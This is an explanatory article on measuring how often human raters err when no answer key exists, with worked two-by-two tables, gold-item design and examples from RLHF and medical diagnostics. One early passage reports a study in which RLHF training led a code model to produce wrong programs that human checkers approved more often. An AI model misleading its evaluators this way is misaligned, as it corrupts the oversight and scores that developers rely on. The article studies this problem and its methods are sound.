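# Estimating how often human raters are wrong when there is no answer key

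## Why rater error is hard to measure, and the terms for it

AI developers rely on people to judge what their systems produce. A rater accepts a model's answer or flags it as wrong, or picks the better of two answers. The developer then uses these verdicts to train the next version of the model or to score the current one. Raters make mistakes, but it is hard to measure how often, because most of the material they judge has no list of correct verdicts to compare theirs with. Statisticians have worked on this problem for decades, often in medicine, where doctors need to know how far to trust a diagnostic test but in many cases can't be certain which patients are ill.

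Human verdicts enter training mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect people's judgments of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those judgments, and then adjust the first model until its outputs score well with the second. They rely on human preferences because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls these preferences "the proxy signal we use to tune our models". Developers vary in how closely they check the raters. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Bai and colleagues did not filter crowdworkers by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality in Anthropic's 2022 RLHF work, beyond banning a few who supplied very poor data. They had let the workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, so there was little basis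 for calling a judgment wrong. That reason for not measuring error does not apply to tasks where an answer is simply right or wrong.

When a model is tested, the raters' verdicts can be the score itself. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, had experts compare unlabelled pieces of work from models and human professionals. The average comparison took over an hour. The best model of that round, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of cases. Two experts who judged the same comparison agreed 71% of the time. We can't work out from the 71% how far the 47.6% would move if the judging were perfect, or even in which direction.

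An unmeasured error rate can also change unnoticed. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a small programming model on a reward that mimicked how people check code, which is to try a few simple tests. They then gave ten students who knew Python ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct. Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points after the training, which a developer with only the approval figures would have recorded as an improvement, but the share of correct programs barely changed. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after the training, the students accepted 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones, and they spent slightly more time on the later ones.

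### The circle

Wen and colleagues could report those percentages because they could check their hurried raters against the work of people who weren't under time pressure. For each programming problem, such people had written a set of tests, 34 on average. For each question about a long passage of text, the choice counted as correct was the one a group of three to five such people had settled on.

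Measuring a rater's error is usually circular, because scoring a rater requires the right answers and those come from raters. The verdict that a project treats as correct for an item is called its reference label, and it can be wrong even when experts supplied it. Some work assumes that human verdicts are correct. For example, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the scores that AI judges give by comparing a sample of the judges' verdicts with human ones, and they state in a footnote that they treat human evaluation as the ground truth. That is reasonable for studying an AI judge, but it doesn't help estimate human error.

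Expert labels turn out to contain many errors when someone rechecks them. Humanity's Last Exam is a widely used test of 2,500 very hard questions with expert-written answers. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had more experts re-examine every question, using AI models' attempted answers as supporting evidence. These reviewers left 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 (in some cases only the explanation attached to the answer), and could not settle the remaining 689. Models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the corrected version. Because the reviewers were also experts, even the 668 unchanged questions have some unknown error rate, though presumably a lower one.

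One way to reduce the work of checking labels is to review only the items on which model and label disagree. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) describes such a review. Among the answers counted as model mistakes, the human annotators' label was wrong in 28.6% of cases for o3-mini and 41.9% for GPT-4o. The reviewers did not look at items on which model and annotator agreed, so if both made the same mistake, it still counted as a correct answer.

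In dentistry, software has been tested against both human readings and independent evidence. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of software that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the reference label was a clinician's reading of the same image the software had examined, or its origin could not be established. One commercial system found 92.3% of the lesions that readers of the same image had agreed on, but only 47.9% of those identified by an independent three-dimensional scan. The two figures may not come from comparable patients, so the choice of reference may not explain the whole gap. However, a lesion that does not show on the X-ray is invisible to both the clinician and the software, so they agree that the tooth is healthy.

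### Two error rates

Suppose a model has given 1,000 answers, of which 200 contain an error and 800 are sound. (What counts as an error in a contested case is a separate matter; here every answer is one or the other.) Rater A judges them all, with these results:

| | A flags it | A accepts it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is flawed | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Answer is sound | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

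This is the two-by-two table of truth against verdict, and the terms for rater error are fractions of its cells. The flawed share is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. The miss rate is the fraction of flawed answers that the rater accepts, here 60 out of 200, or 30%. The false-alarm rate is the fraction of sound answers that the rater flags, 80 out of 800, or 10%. Overall accuracy is the fraction of all verdicts that are right, (140 + 720) / 1,000, or 86%. It depends on the other three quantities:

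accuracy = 1 − (flawed share × miss rate + sound share × false-alarm rate)

Medical writers use the same table with disease in place of flaws, as in *From blue November to broader diagnosis*. They call the flawed share prevalence, and they report sensitivity (one minus the miss rate) and specificity (one minus the false-alarm rate). Much of the work on AI evaluation instead treats "correct" as the positive result, so what Wen and colleagues call the false positive rate is the miss rate here.

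The formula shows why accuracy alone is a poor description of a rater. Somebody who accepts every answer without reading it has a miss rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of zero, and with 20% of the answers flawed this person is 80% accurate. Rater A, who finds most of the flaws, is only six points better. Two more raters complete the example:

| Rater | Flaws caught, of 200 | Sound answers flagged, of 800 | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
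|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 80 | 30% | 10% | 86% |
| B | 120 | 40 | 40% | 5% | 88% |
| C | 160 | 80 | 20% | 10% | 88% |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |

B and C are equally accurate, but B lets through twice as many flaws as C, and C raises twice as many false alarms. The tie also depends on the share of answers that are flawed. If the model improves until only 5% of its answers are flawed, and the raters' miss and false-alarm rates stay the same, B's accuracy rises to about 93% and C's to 89.5%, while the person who accepts everything outscores both at 95%. If half the answers are flawed, C's accuracy is 85% and B's is 77.5%. A rater's accuracy on one batch of answers is therefore a poor guide to their accuracy on another.

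According to *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, radiologists made errors on 33% of films that contained an abnormality, judged against a consensus of experts, but the error rate in ordinary practice, where many films are normal, is about 4%. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* gives similar figures, about 30% in retrospective studies and 3–5% in day-to-day practice. The mix of cases could account for most of the gap. If one film in ten were abnormal, and radiologists missed a third of those and never raised a false alarm, they would be wrong on 3.3% of all films. The underlying studies also counted errors in different ways, so this arithmetic is only an illustration and may not fully explain the gap.

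The miss rate and the false-alarm rate can also be very different. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check whether citations are genuine, includes a trial in which the raters were three AI models rather than people. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of 132 citations. It missed 2.5% of the 80 fabricated citations and wrongly flagged about 67% of the 52 that pointed to real papers. Those 52 had earlier been mislabeled in the benchmark, so they were unusually hard cases, and the false-alarm rate on ordinary citations is probably much lower.

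For a developer, the practical harm of rater error is a distorted model score. Rater A accepts 780 of the 1,000 answers, which suggests that the model is right 78% of the time. The true figure is 80%, but A's estimate is this close only by luck. Lee and colleagues show that an AI judge with the same two error rates as A overstates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is above 75%. If a model improved from 50% to 80%, A's ratings would show an improvement from 60% to 78%.

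### When two raters miss the same flaws

Teams that doubt their raters often have two of them rate each answer. The second rating adds less information when both raters make the same mistakes.

In the base case of the example, A and B miss the same flaw only by chance. A misses 30% of flaws and B misses 40%, so both miss 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of them, which is 24 of the 200. Multiplying the rates assumes conditional independence, which means that among items with the same true label, one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. A's and B's verdicts are not independent overall, because both raters react to the same flaws. A flags 220 answers and B flags 160, so if their verdicts were unrelated they would flag about 35 of the same answers, but they flag 88 of the same answers.

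The standard statistical model of rating data assumes that raters' votes are independent of one another once the truth is fixed. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, calculate the probability of a set of votes by multiplying the raters' individual probabilities together for each possible truth, then adding up the results, weighted by how common each truth is. The probability that A and B both accept an answer is then 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.708, or 708 answers in 1,000.

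In the shared-miss case, A and B keep their miss and false-alarm rates but tend to overlook the same flaws. There are 110 flaws that both find and 50 that both miss. Nothing changes on the sound answers, and C's mistakes remain independent of A's and B's.

| | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 flawed answers, base case | 84 | 56 | 36 | 24 |
| 200 flawed answers, shared-miss case | 110 | 30 | 10 | 50 |
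| 800 sound answers, both cases | 4 | 76 | 36 | 684 |
| All 1,000 answers, base case | 88 | 132 | 72 | 708 |
| All 1,000 answers, shared-miss case | 114 | 106 | 46 | 734 |

Conditional independence fails in the shared-miss case. Of the 60 flaws that A misses, B misses 50 (83%), compared with 24 (B's usual 40%) in the base case. B is therefore of little use on the flaws that A misses. A and B also disagree on fewer answers, 152 instead of 204, although neither is more accurate.

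The shared-miss case is probably the more realistic of the two, because some errors are hard for everybody to spot. The students in the experiment by Wen and colleagues relied on a few simple tests, and after RLHF the model produced wrong programs that passed all of them. Another student with the same habits would very likely have accepted the same programs. Without an answer key, a project doesn't know at the start which case it is in. It has only four totals, such as 88, 132, 72 and 708, and must estimate the flawed share and four error rates from them.

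### Ways out of the circle

Four numbers that must sum to 1,000 contain only three independent pieces of information, too few to determine five unknowns, so estimating them requires more data or assumptions. Medical researchers have developed many methods for supplying these. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 209 articles on how to assess a medical test when the gold standard, a perfect reference, is missing for some or all patients. Some methods use a gold standard for a subsample of patients, some use a flawed reference whose error rates are known, and others apply several flawed tests to the same people. The last approach goes back at least to Dawid and Skene (1979), whose *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* presented a model for estimating individual observers' error rates when the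 patient's true response is not available.

People who evaluate AI systems can also insert errors themselves, which doctors mostly cannot do. OpenAI inserted bugs into computer code, and according to *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), AI critics caught many more of them than contractors representative of those who worked on ChatGPT did.

The sources of information differ in what a project must take on trust to use them:

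| Source of information | How a project uses it | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Outside knowledge of some answers | Mix gold items, whose correct verdict is known in advance, into a rater's work; have experts adjudicate a sample of verdicts | The known answers are right, and the items resemble the rest |
| Errors one has made oneself | Plant errors of known type and count how many the rater flags | Planted errors are as hard to spot as natural ones |
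| Repetition | Give the same rater the same item twice | The rater has forgotten the first verdict; a mistake made both times stays hidden |
| Overlap between raters | Compare several raters' verdicts on the same items, and infer the error rates or the number of flaws that nobody found | Some account of how the raters' mistakes are related, most often conditional independence |

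## Deciding what counts as an error

All of these methods assume that an answer is either flawed or sound, and the running example simply stipulated which was which. In a real project somebody has to choose the standard, and the error rates depend on the choice. Suppose 60 of the 800 sound answers leave out a caveat, and the instructions to raters have no rule about caveats. A dislikes the omission and flagged 40 of the 60. B doesn't mind it and flagged 5. The project can treat these answers in three ways:

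| The 60 answers count as | A: misses | A: false alarms | A: accuracy | B: misses | B: false alarms | B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 30% | 10% | 86% | 40% | 5% | 88% |
| Flawed | 31% | 5% | 88% | 52% | 5% | 83% |
| Neither (left out) | 30% | 5% | 89% | 40% | 5% | 88% |

With the same verdicts, rater B is more accurate than rater A if the omission is harmless and less accurate if it is a flaw.

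### Three things a rater can be wrong about

A verdict may aim at a fact, at what a written guideline requires, or at what some group of people prefers.

On a question of fact, a rater is wrong if their answer is false. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is. A rater who marks it false is wrong, no matter how many other raters do the same. Whether a program runs and whether a cited paper exists are also questions of fact.

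When raters have a guideline, an error is a departure from it. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied 350 conversations with a chatbot, each judged for safety by 123 people. The raters were asked to judge only the chatbot's reply. Some were wrong because they marked a conversation unsafe for something harmful the user had said, even though the reply was safe. Others marked a reply unsafe because the chatbot had changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts labelled it "safe", but the policy did not make clear whether changing the subject was good enough. Until somebody adds a rule about this, calling these raters wrong means only that they disagreed with the experts.

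Developers often ask raters which of two answers is better. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined why raters choose differently and found that common causes were the layout of the response, personal taste, and disagreement over refusals. If two accurate answers differ only in that one is a list and the other is in paragraphs, a rater who prefers the list has not made a mistake, though they could still have clicked the wrong button. If most users want paragraphs and the project happened to hire raters who like lists, its conclusions about users could be wrong, but that is a sampling error rather than a mistake by the raters.

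Raters can label the same material by applying a guideline or by giving their own opinion. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls these the prescriptive and descriptive approaches. In its experiment, three groups of 20 people labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Those asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful agreed with one another 73.9% of the time on average. Those given only a short definition of hate speech agreed 72.5% of the time, so a definition alone did not help. Those given detailed guidelines agreed 93.7% of the time. The guidelines evidently made raters more consistent, though consistent raters can still share a misreading of the rules.

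Röttger and colleagues point out that in a descriptive project, a disagreement may be a difference of belief or a mistake, and it is hard to tell which without a correct label. They also estimate that representing a population's views takes dozens, if not hundreds, of raters per item, which makes a proper survey expensive.

### Stand-ins for the truth

Even when an item has a right answer, a project usually has to make do with a substitute for it.

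The best substitute for an answer key is an objective check, such as running a program on test cases. But the check may cover less than the question does. A program that fails only on untested inputs would pass every test, and looking up a citation confirms that the paper exists, but not that it supports the claim.

A later outcome, such as a released program crashing or a patient falling ill, can also serve as the standard for judging a rating. But the program or patient may have changed since the rating. For this reason, Umemneku Chikere and colleagues say that patients should take the test under study and the reference test within a short time of each other. In many projects, outcomes also reveal misses but not false alarms, because if raters reject a program, nobody releases it or learns that it would have worked.

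When there is no independent way to check a label, a common choice is to ask an expert panel. Weissfeld, Baselski and colleagues (2024), in *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC*, describe consensus as a process in which members amend a proposal until everyone, not just a majority, can support it, even if some still disagree on particular points. A panel's label may therefore be a compromise, which is reasonable for medical guidance but less clearly a way to establish a fact. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) concerns experts who rated the safety of AI in mental health, and it attributes their disagreement to differing frameworks and norms. If that is right, a larger panel would not average out the disagreement.

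The composite reference standard combines several imperfect tests by a rule that the researchers fix beforehand. In the running example, a project could judge A against B and C together, counting an answer as flawed whenever B or C flags it. In the base case, where all three raters' mistakes are independent, this rule correctly labels 184 of the 200 flawed answers but also labels 116 sound answers as flawed. A accepts most of those 116, and each acceptance counts as a miss, so A's miss rate appears to be 53% when it is really 30%. If the project instead requires flags from both B and C, A's apparent miss rate is 32%, close to the true rate. However, this rule labels 104 flawed answers as sound, so A's false-alarm rate appears to be 17% when it is really 10%.

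The project must also keep A out of the composite. If A had a vote and one flag were enough, every answer that A flagged would count as flawed, so A's false-alarm rate would be zero no matter how accurate A was. Medical researchers call this incorporation bias.

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues sort the methods for tests without a perfect reference according to what the researchers have available:

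| What researchers have | What they can do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect reference, but only for some patients | 51 statistical methods, most of which correct for which patients got the reference test | Patients who got it may not resemble the others (verification bias) |
| An imperfect reference with known error rates | Seven algebraic corrections, one of which gives upper and lower bounds | The known rates have to hold for these patients |
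| Several imperfect references | Discrepancy analysis, latent class models, a composite, a panel | Each needs its own assumptions about the references |
| None of these | Agreement studies, the share of positive results, trials on cases of known status | Agreement and positive shares are only exploratory |

In discrepancy analysis, researchers give a patient a further test only if the new test and the reference disagree. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues warn that this method produces biased estimates. The check of argument labels in the previous section has the same weakness, because it covered only items on which the model and the annotator disagreed. Some researchers now also retest a sample of the agreeing cases, but it is not yet clear that this removes the bias.

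### Why labels differ

When three raters accept an answer and one flags it, there are at least four possible explanations.

- The item is ambiguous. Chew and colleagues give the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", in which either the bird or the cage might be the talker.
- The guideline is unclear, as with the chatbot that changed the subject.
- The raters have different values. In one conversation that Oesterling and colleagues describe, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot later replied kindly and moved on. Millennial raters tended to find this unsafe, and older raters were more likely to accept it.
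- Somebody slipped, by misreading the item or pressing the wrong key.

Oesterling and colleagues recommend better training and quality control when raters make mistakes of execution, a clearer policy when its wording is ambiguous, and deliberation about whose views to include when values differ. They admit that vague wording and differing values can be hard to separate. For example, a policy that asks for outputs to "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood" is vague, but anyone who makes it more precise has to favor some people's values over others'.

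The votes alone won't show why raters disagree. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) points out that standard agreement statistics can be equally low whether raters are careless, the task is subjective or the instructions are incomplete. Asking raters for their reasons helps. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four people label 500 pairs of sentences for natural language inference, which means deciding whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The raters wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. At least a month later, each of them judged all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. The study counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it later rejected their own explanation for it.

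Raters stood by 88.6% of their own explanations. Counting each label once per item, 129 of the 878 labels (14.7%) were errors by this definition. A different definition would give a different figure. In one pair, for example, the price of newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents" in the first sentence and can be as much as $5 in the second. One rater called this a contradiction and later withdrew the explanation, but two of the other three found the explanation sensible. The label is therefore an error judged by its author's later decision, but valid judged by the majority of the other raters.

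### A model with four components

Chew and colleagues used the same data to measure how much each source of variation contributes. In their model, a rater's tendency to give the correct label is a sum:

tendency = true label + item difficulty + rater's stable habits + momentary noise

A standard curve then converts the sum into a probability. For tasks where people may legitimately differ, the model includes a fourth component, each rater's own stable reading of the item, so the true label can vary from person to person.

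Chew and colleagues defined error in two ways. When they compared labels with the consensus (the label whose explanations won the most approval), errors depended more on the item than on the rater, and the odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items. When they compared labels with the rater's own later verdict, the differences between items almost vanished, raters differed widely, and the odds of an error were about a third lower on ambiguous items. People mostly stood by their reading of an ambiguous item even if others read it differently. Chew and colleagues also modelled who approved whose explanations, and found that some pairs of raters consistently agreed more than others. They conclude that disagreement in this dataset looks more like several stable readings than random mistakes about one truth.

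Several features of the study weaken that conclusion. An item counted as ambiguous if raters had found more than one label valid for it, and on such an item some labels will almost inevitably differ from the consensus. Part of the ninefold difference therefore comes from the coding itself. The coding may also help explain why raters rejected fewer of their own labels on ambiguous items, since a rejected label is less likely to make an item count as ambiguous. The study also can't measure momentary noise, because its two "trials" are two ways of scoring the same label, not repeat judgments.

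The analysis of who approved whose explanations is also less clear-cut than the conclusion. Chew and colleagues propose that if each rater has a separate truth, the variance between the people who wrote the labels, and between pairs of raters, should far exceed the variance between items. The variance between items was about four times that between pairs (0.94 against 0.23), and the variance between writers was close to zero. The largest component, 1.16, was between judges, which may only mean that some people approve explanations more readily than others. The data come from four raters and one task, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew the items from sentences known to divide raters. Chew and colleagues note that two raters may agree because they share a shortcut or had the same training.

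### Whether disagreement is error at all

Many researchers who work on language data object to treating variation as error. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) summarises their case. Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity in the items, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed that in natural language inference it persists as more ratings come in. If the disagreement came from random slips, one label would come to dominate with enough raters. On this view, a majority vote discards information, sometimes including the views of a minority. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) distinguishes a weak version of the position, keeping every rater's label, from a strong version, using the disagreement when training and evaluating models.

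A dataset that keeps every label can still contain invalid ones. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) attributes some variation to misinterpretation and estimates how much by checking labels by hand. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) favours preserving disagreement but acknowledges that users of such data must still ask which labels are errors, a question it leaves open. The withdrawn labels in the study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues are harder to explain as valid disagreement, because the people who gave them no longer defended them.

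The objection has little force on factual questions. Students in an experiment by Wen and colleagues accepted nearly half of a set of programs that were wrong from any perspective. On safety questions, the objection applies only in some cases. Röttger and colleagues observe that a company that moderates content needs labels that follow its own policy, even if other policies would be defensible. A rater who judges the user's words when the task was to judge the reply has made a mistake under almost any policy. But the objection holds where the policy has a gap, and a project that scores raters as wrong there is measuring a flaw in its guideline.

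### Sorting the items before computing any rate

Statistical models of votes don't separate items that have a right answer from matters of preference. Pullin and colleagues aim to estimate each item's true class "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined", but the calculation gives an estimate even when it isn't. Given votes on whether lists or paragraphs are better, it would produce a "true" preference and an error rate for everyone who likes the other format. People have to sort the items first, and they can do it as follows.

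1. Write down what the labels are for. A project that wants to enforce a policy needs a guideline, and a project that wants to know what users like needs a sample of users.
2. For each item, ask whether evidence other than people's opinions would settle it. If so, the item **has an answer**, even if the evidence is too expensive to collect and even if most raters find the question hard.
3. Give the remaining items to two people who have not seen the votes, and have each of them name the rule in the guideline that decides the item. If they name a rule and reach the same verdict, the **answer depends on the guideline**, and the project should record which version it used. If they can't, somebody should add a rule and sort the item again, or decide that the project has no reason to impose one.
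4. What is left has **no single answer**. The project can report how the votes split, but a miss rate would mean nothing. Raters can still slip on these items, and asking the same person twice may reveal it.
5. Compute error rates separately for the items with an answer and the items that depend on the guideline. If the sorters were unsure about some items, compute the rates both ways, as with the 60 missing caveats.

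Setting aside the answers that raters disagree on saves effort, but it makes the raters look more accurate than they are. In the base case of the running example, A and B disagree on 204 answers. If the project dropped all of them as ambiguous, 108 flawed answers would remain, of which both raters caught 84 and both missed 24. Each rater would appear to miss 22% of flawed answers, when A really misses 30% and B 40%, and their false-alarm rates would appear to be below 1%.

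## Testing raters on items with known answers

Once it is clear which items have a correct answer, the most direct way to estimate a rater's error rates is to include some gold items, whose answers are already known. Comparing the rater's verdicts with those answers gives a miss rate and a false-alarm rate. The method assumes that the rater errs at the same rates on all other items, and most problems with gold items come from that assumption.

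### Where the answers come from

Some tasks have answers that can be checked mechanically. For programming problems, the test suites that Wen and colleagues used would supply known answers, because they determine whether a program is correct however hard that is for a person to judge. Even a program that most raters misjudge can therefore be a gold item.

A project can also start with an answer and write the item to fit it, for example by working out a sum and asking raters whether a stated result is right. Software can produce such items in bulk, and *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) reports that this raises the share of gold questions without much extra cost. Planting an error to make a flawed item brings other problems.

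Experts usually label some of the items beforehand. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) write in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that the answers must be certain and the items must look like the rest of the work. They suggest using a reward model, which RLHF trains to predict people's judgments, to select the pairs of chatbot answers on which it is most confident, and then having experts filter those pairs.

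One of their models of rater behaviour shows why certainty matters. Suppose a rater pays attention to a fraction θ of the items and guesses on the others. If an attentive person picks the better of two answers with probability p, this rater picks it with probability

θ × p + (1 − θ) × ½

On a two-choice item that every attentive person gets right, somebody who pays attention 80% of the time is right 90% of the time, and somebody who always guesses is right half the time. If attentive people split evenly on an item, both raters are right half the time, so the item can't measure attention. Items that every attentive person gets right can't show whether a careful rater is able to find a subtle flaw.

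### How many flawed items and how many sound ones

A gold set needs both flawed and sound items. A rater who flags everything would get a perfect score if all the items were flawed, as would a rater who accepts everything if they were all sound. In the running example, a set with only flawed items would make B look like the worst of the three raters and hide B's low false-alarm rate.

The number of items of each kind determines the precision of each rate. Suppose rater A misses 30% of the flawed gold items in sets of different sizes:

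| Flawed gold items | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 40 | 12 | 30% | 18% to 45% |
| 200 | 60 | 30% | 24% to 37% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 27% to 33% |

These are Wilson intervals, which behave well for small samples. If p is the observed rate, n the number of items and z = 1.96, the limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

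For large n, the interval's width shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes about four times as many items. Only flawed items count towards n for the miss rate, and only sound items count for the false-alarm rate. If A flags 4 of 40 sound gold items, the estimated false-alarm rate is 10%, with an interval from 4% to 23%.

If the gold set had the same mix as the work, with 20% of the answers flawed, a project would need 1,000 gold items to get 200 flawed ones. With equal numbers of flawed and sound items, it would need only 400. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes an early experiment in which a uniform distribution of gold questions gave the best precision from raters. The extra flaws might make raters more suspicious than usual, but they change the overall mix only slightly. If a tenth of the items are gold and half of those are flawed, the share of flawed items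 that a rater sees rises from 20% to 23%.

A project with a balanced test set should report the two rates separately, because a rater's overall accuracy on the set will differ from their accuracy on the actual work. Rater A, for example, is 80% accurate on the set and 86% accurate on the work.

Published rules of thumb for the number of gold items are usually not designed for estimating one rater's error rate. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, looked for the number of gold items per rater that gives the best combined answer from the whole crowd, on quantities such as prices. More gold items give a better estimate of each rater's bias but leave fewer judgments for the real items. When a project scores raters on gold alone, the best number is roughly the square root of the number of items each rater handles, or about 31 for a rater who judges 1,000. The combined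 answer can be good even if the project knows little about any one rater. For example, if 16 of the 31 gold items were flawed and A missed 5, the interval for A's miss rate would run from 14% to 56%.

*CDAS* (2012) found that estimates of rater accuracy became stable once more than 10% of the items were checked. But 10% of a small job may be only a handful of items, so a fixed percentage isn't a safe rule. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024) examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets and found that the samples used to estimate error rates tended to be too small to support sound conclusions.

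### Hiding the items and scoring the raters

*Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), which had people label images, tested its raters in a typical way. Raters first had to score at least 85% on an exam. After that, each new task had a 10% chance of being a gold item, drawn from a set of about 2,000 images. Raters could do at most 200 tasks a day, so the busiest saw about 20 gold items daily.

To turn such a scheme into an estimate, a project can proceed as follows.

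1. Match the gold items to the ordinary ones in length, layout, file names and any other detail that a rater can see.
2. Place them at random points in each rater's work, and never show a rater the same one twice.
3. Record the first verdict, before the rater gets any feedback.
4. Work out each rater's miss rate from the flawed gold items and their false-alarm rate from the sound ones, and attach an interval to each.

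### Small samples for many raters

A large project may have 50 raters and only ten flawed gold items for each. If all 50 truly miss 30% of flaws, each has a 2.8% chance of catching all ten, so one or two perfect scores are likely by luck. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) simulated 31 raters with ten gold questions each. Choosing raters with a method that treated the raw gold scores as exact worked slightly worse than using one that corrected for noise in the scores.

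Pooling reduces the noise by moving each rater's rate towards the average of the group. Suppose the average miss rate over the 50 raters is 30% and the individual rates have a standard deviation of about 17 points. With ten items each, chance alone would produce about 14 points. Variances add, so the true rates must vary by about √(17.3² − 14.1²) = 10 points. In the usual model for this situation, where the true rates follow a beta distribution, the group average is then worth as much as 20 extra items per rater:

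pooled miss rate = (rater's misses + 20 × 0.30) / (rater's flawed gold items + 20)

A rater who missed none of ten items gets an estimate of 20%, and one who missed six gets 40%. With 200 items, the group affects the estimate much less, and a rater who missed 120 of them moves only from 60% to 57%. If the group contains two quite different kinds of rater, such as specialists and beginners, it is better to pool each kind separately.

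None of these calculations helps when the gold items differ from the rest of the work, because the intervals account only for chance in which gold items a rater got.

### Gold items that are too easy

Suppose 120 of the 200 flaws in the running example are obvious and 80 are subtle, and A misses 12 of the obvious ones (10%) and 48 of the subtle ones (60%). A's overall miss rate is still 30%. If the project's experts agreed only on the obvious flaws, and the project made 200 gold items of that sort, A would miss about 20. The project would report a miss rate of 10% with an interval from 7% to 15%, and a larger gold set would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

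Choosing items that raters agree on tends to select easy ones. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that AI models labelled alike, and much less often on texts the models labelled differently. *QuALITY* (2021), a set of questions about long passages, kept the 88.4% of questions that had a majority answer and that most raters considered clear. Three new raters then answered each question in a sample. Their majority vote differed from the accepted answer on 3.0% of the easy questions and 10.9% of the hard ones, where "hard" meant that most people had got the question wrong under time pressure. A gold set drawn from the easy half would have understated the error rate on the hard half by a factor of more than three, and the discarded questions were probably harder still.

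In *Play Favorites* (2025), raters got over 97% of the attention checks right. These checks were answers written to deserve a low rating. When the raters judged the completeness of ordinary answers, they matched experts 87% of the time, even though any rating between the lowest and the highest of three experts counted as a match.

Gold sets can also get easier as a project goes on. For *SemStyle* (2018), researchers collecting ratings of image captions began with questions they considered clear examples. They revised or removed those that raters consistently got wrong, and added new ones on which all three raters had agreed. Some of the removed questions may have had wrong answers, but others may just have been hard. A project can tell them apart by asking an expert who hasn't seen the original answer to judge the question again. It should keep the question if the expert gives the same answer.

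The same thing happens in medicine, where it is a form of spectrum bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a meta-analysis in which the accuracy of MRI scans at detecting ruptured breast implants was 14 times higher in studies of patients who had symptoms (presumably in odds, since a percentage couldn't rise that far). Using agreement between raters as the reference label can also narrow the range of cases unintentionally. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* compared each reader with the other two, but excluded every case on which those two disagreed.

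A project can avoid this bias by drawing its gold items at random from the work, before anybody knows which are easy, and settling the correct answer for every one. *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021) put aside 45 randomly chosen items out of each set of 385 and labelled them by hand. Such a small random sample gives a less precise estimate. If 20% of the items were flawed, 45 would contain about nine flawed ones, and a rater who missed three of those would have an interval for their miss rate from 12% to 65%. A project that knows roughly how common subtle flaws are can do better by collecting enough gold items of each difficulty and weighting the results by how common each difficulty is. For A, that gives a miss rate of 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 60% = 30%.

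### Gold items that raters recognise

If raters can tell which items are gold, they can be careful with those and hurry through the rest. Their error rate on gold items is then a poor estimate of their error rate on the other items. The easiest gold items to recognise are attention checks that tell the rater which option to choose.

Liu and colleagues compared obvious gold items with hidden ones in an experiment on 90 people from Prolific, a website that recruits participants for studies. Each person saw nine pairs of chatbot answers, chose the safer answer in each pair, and received a bonus for getting two gold pairs right. For half the participants, the gold pairs included an instruction such as "Please select Response 2", and for the other half they looked like any other pair.

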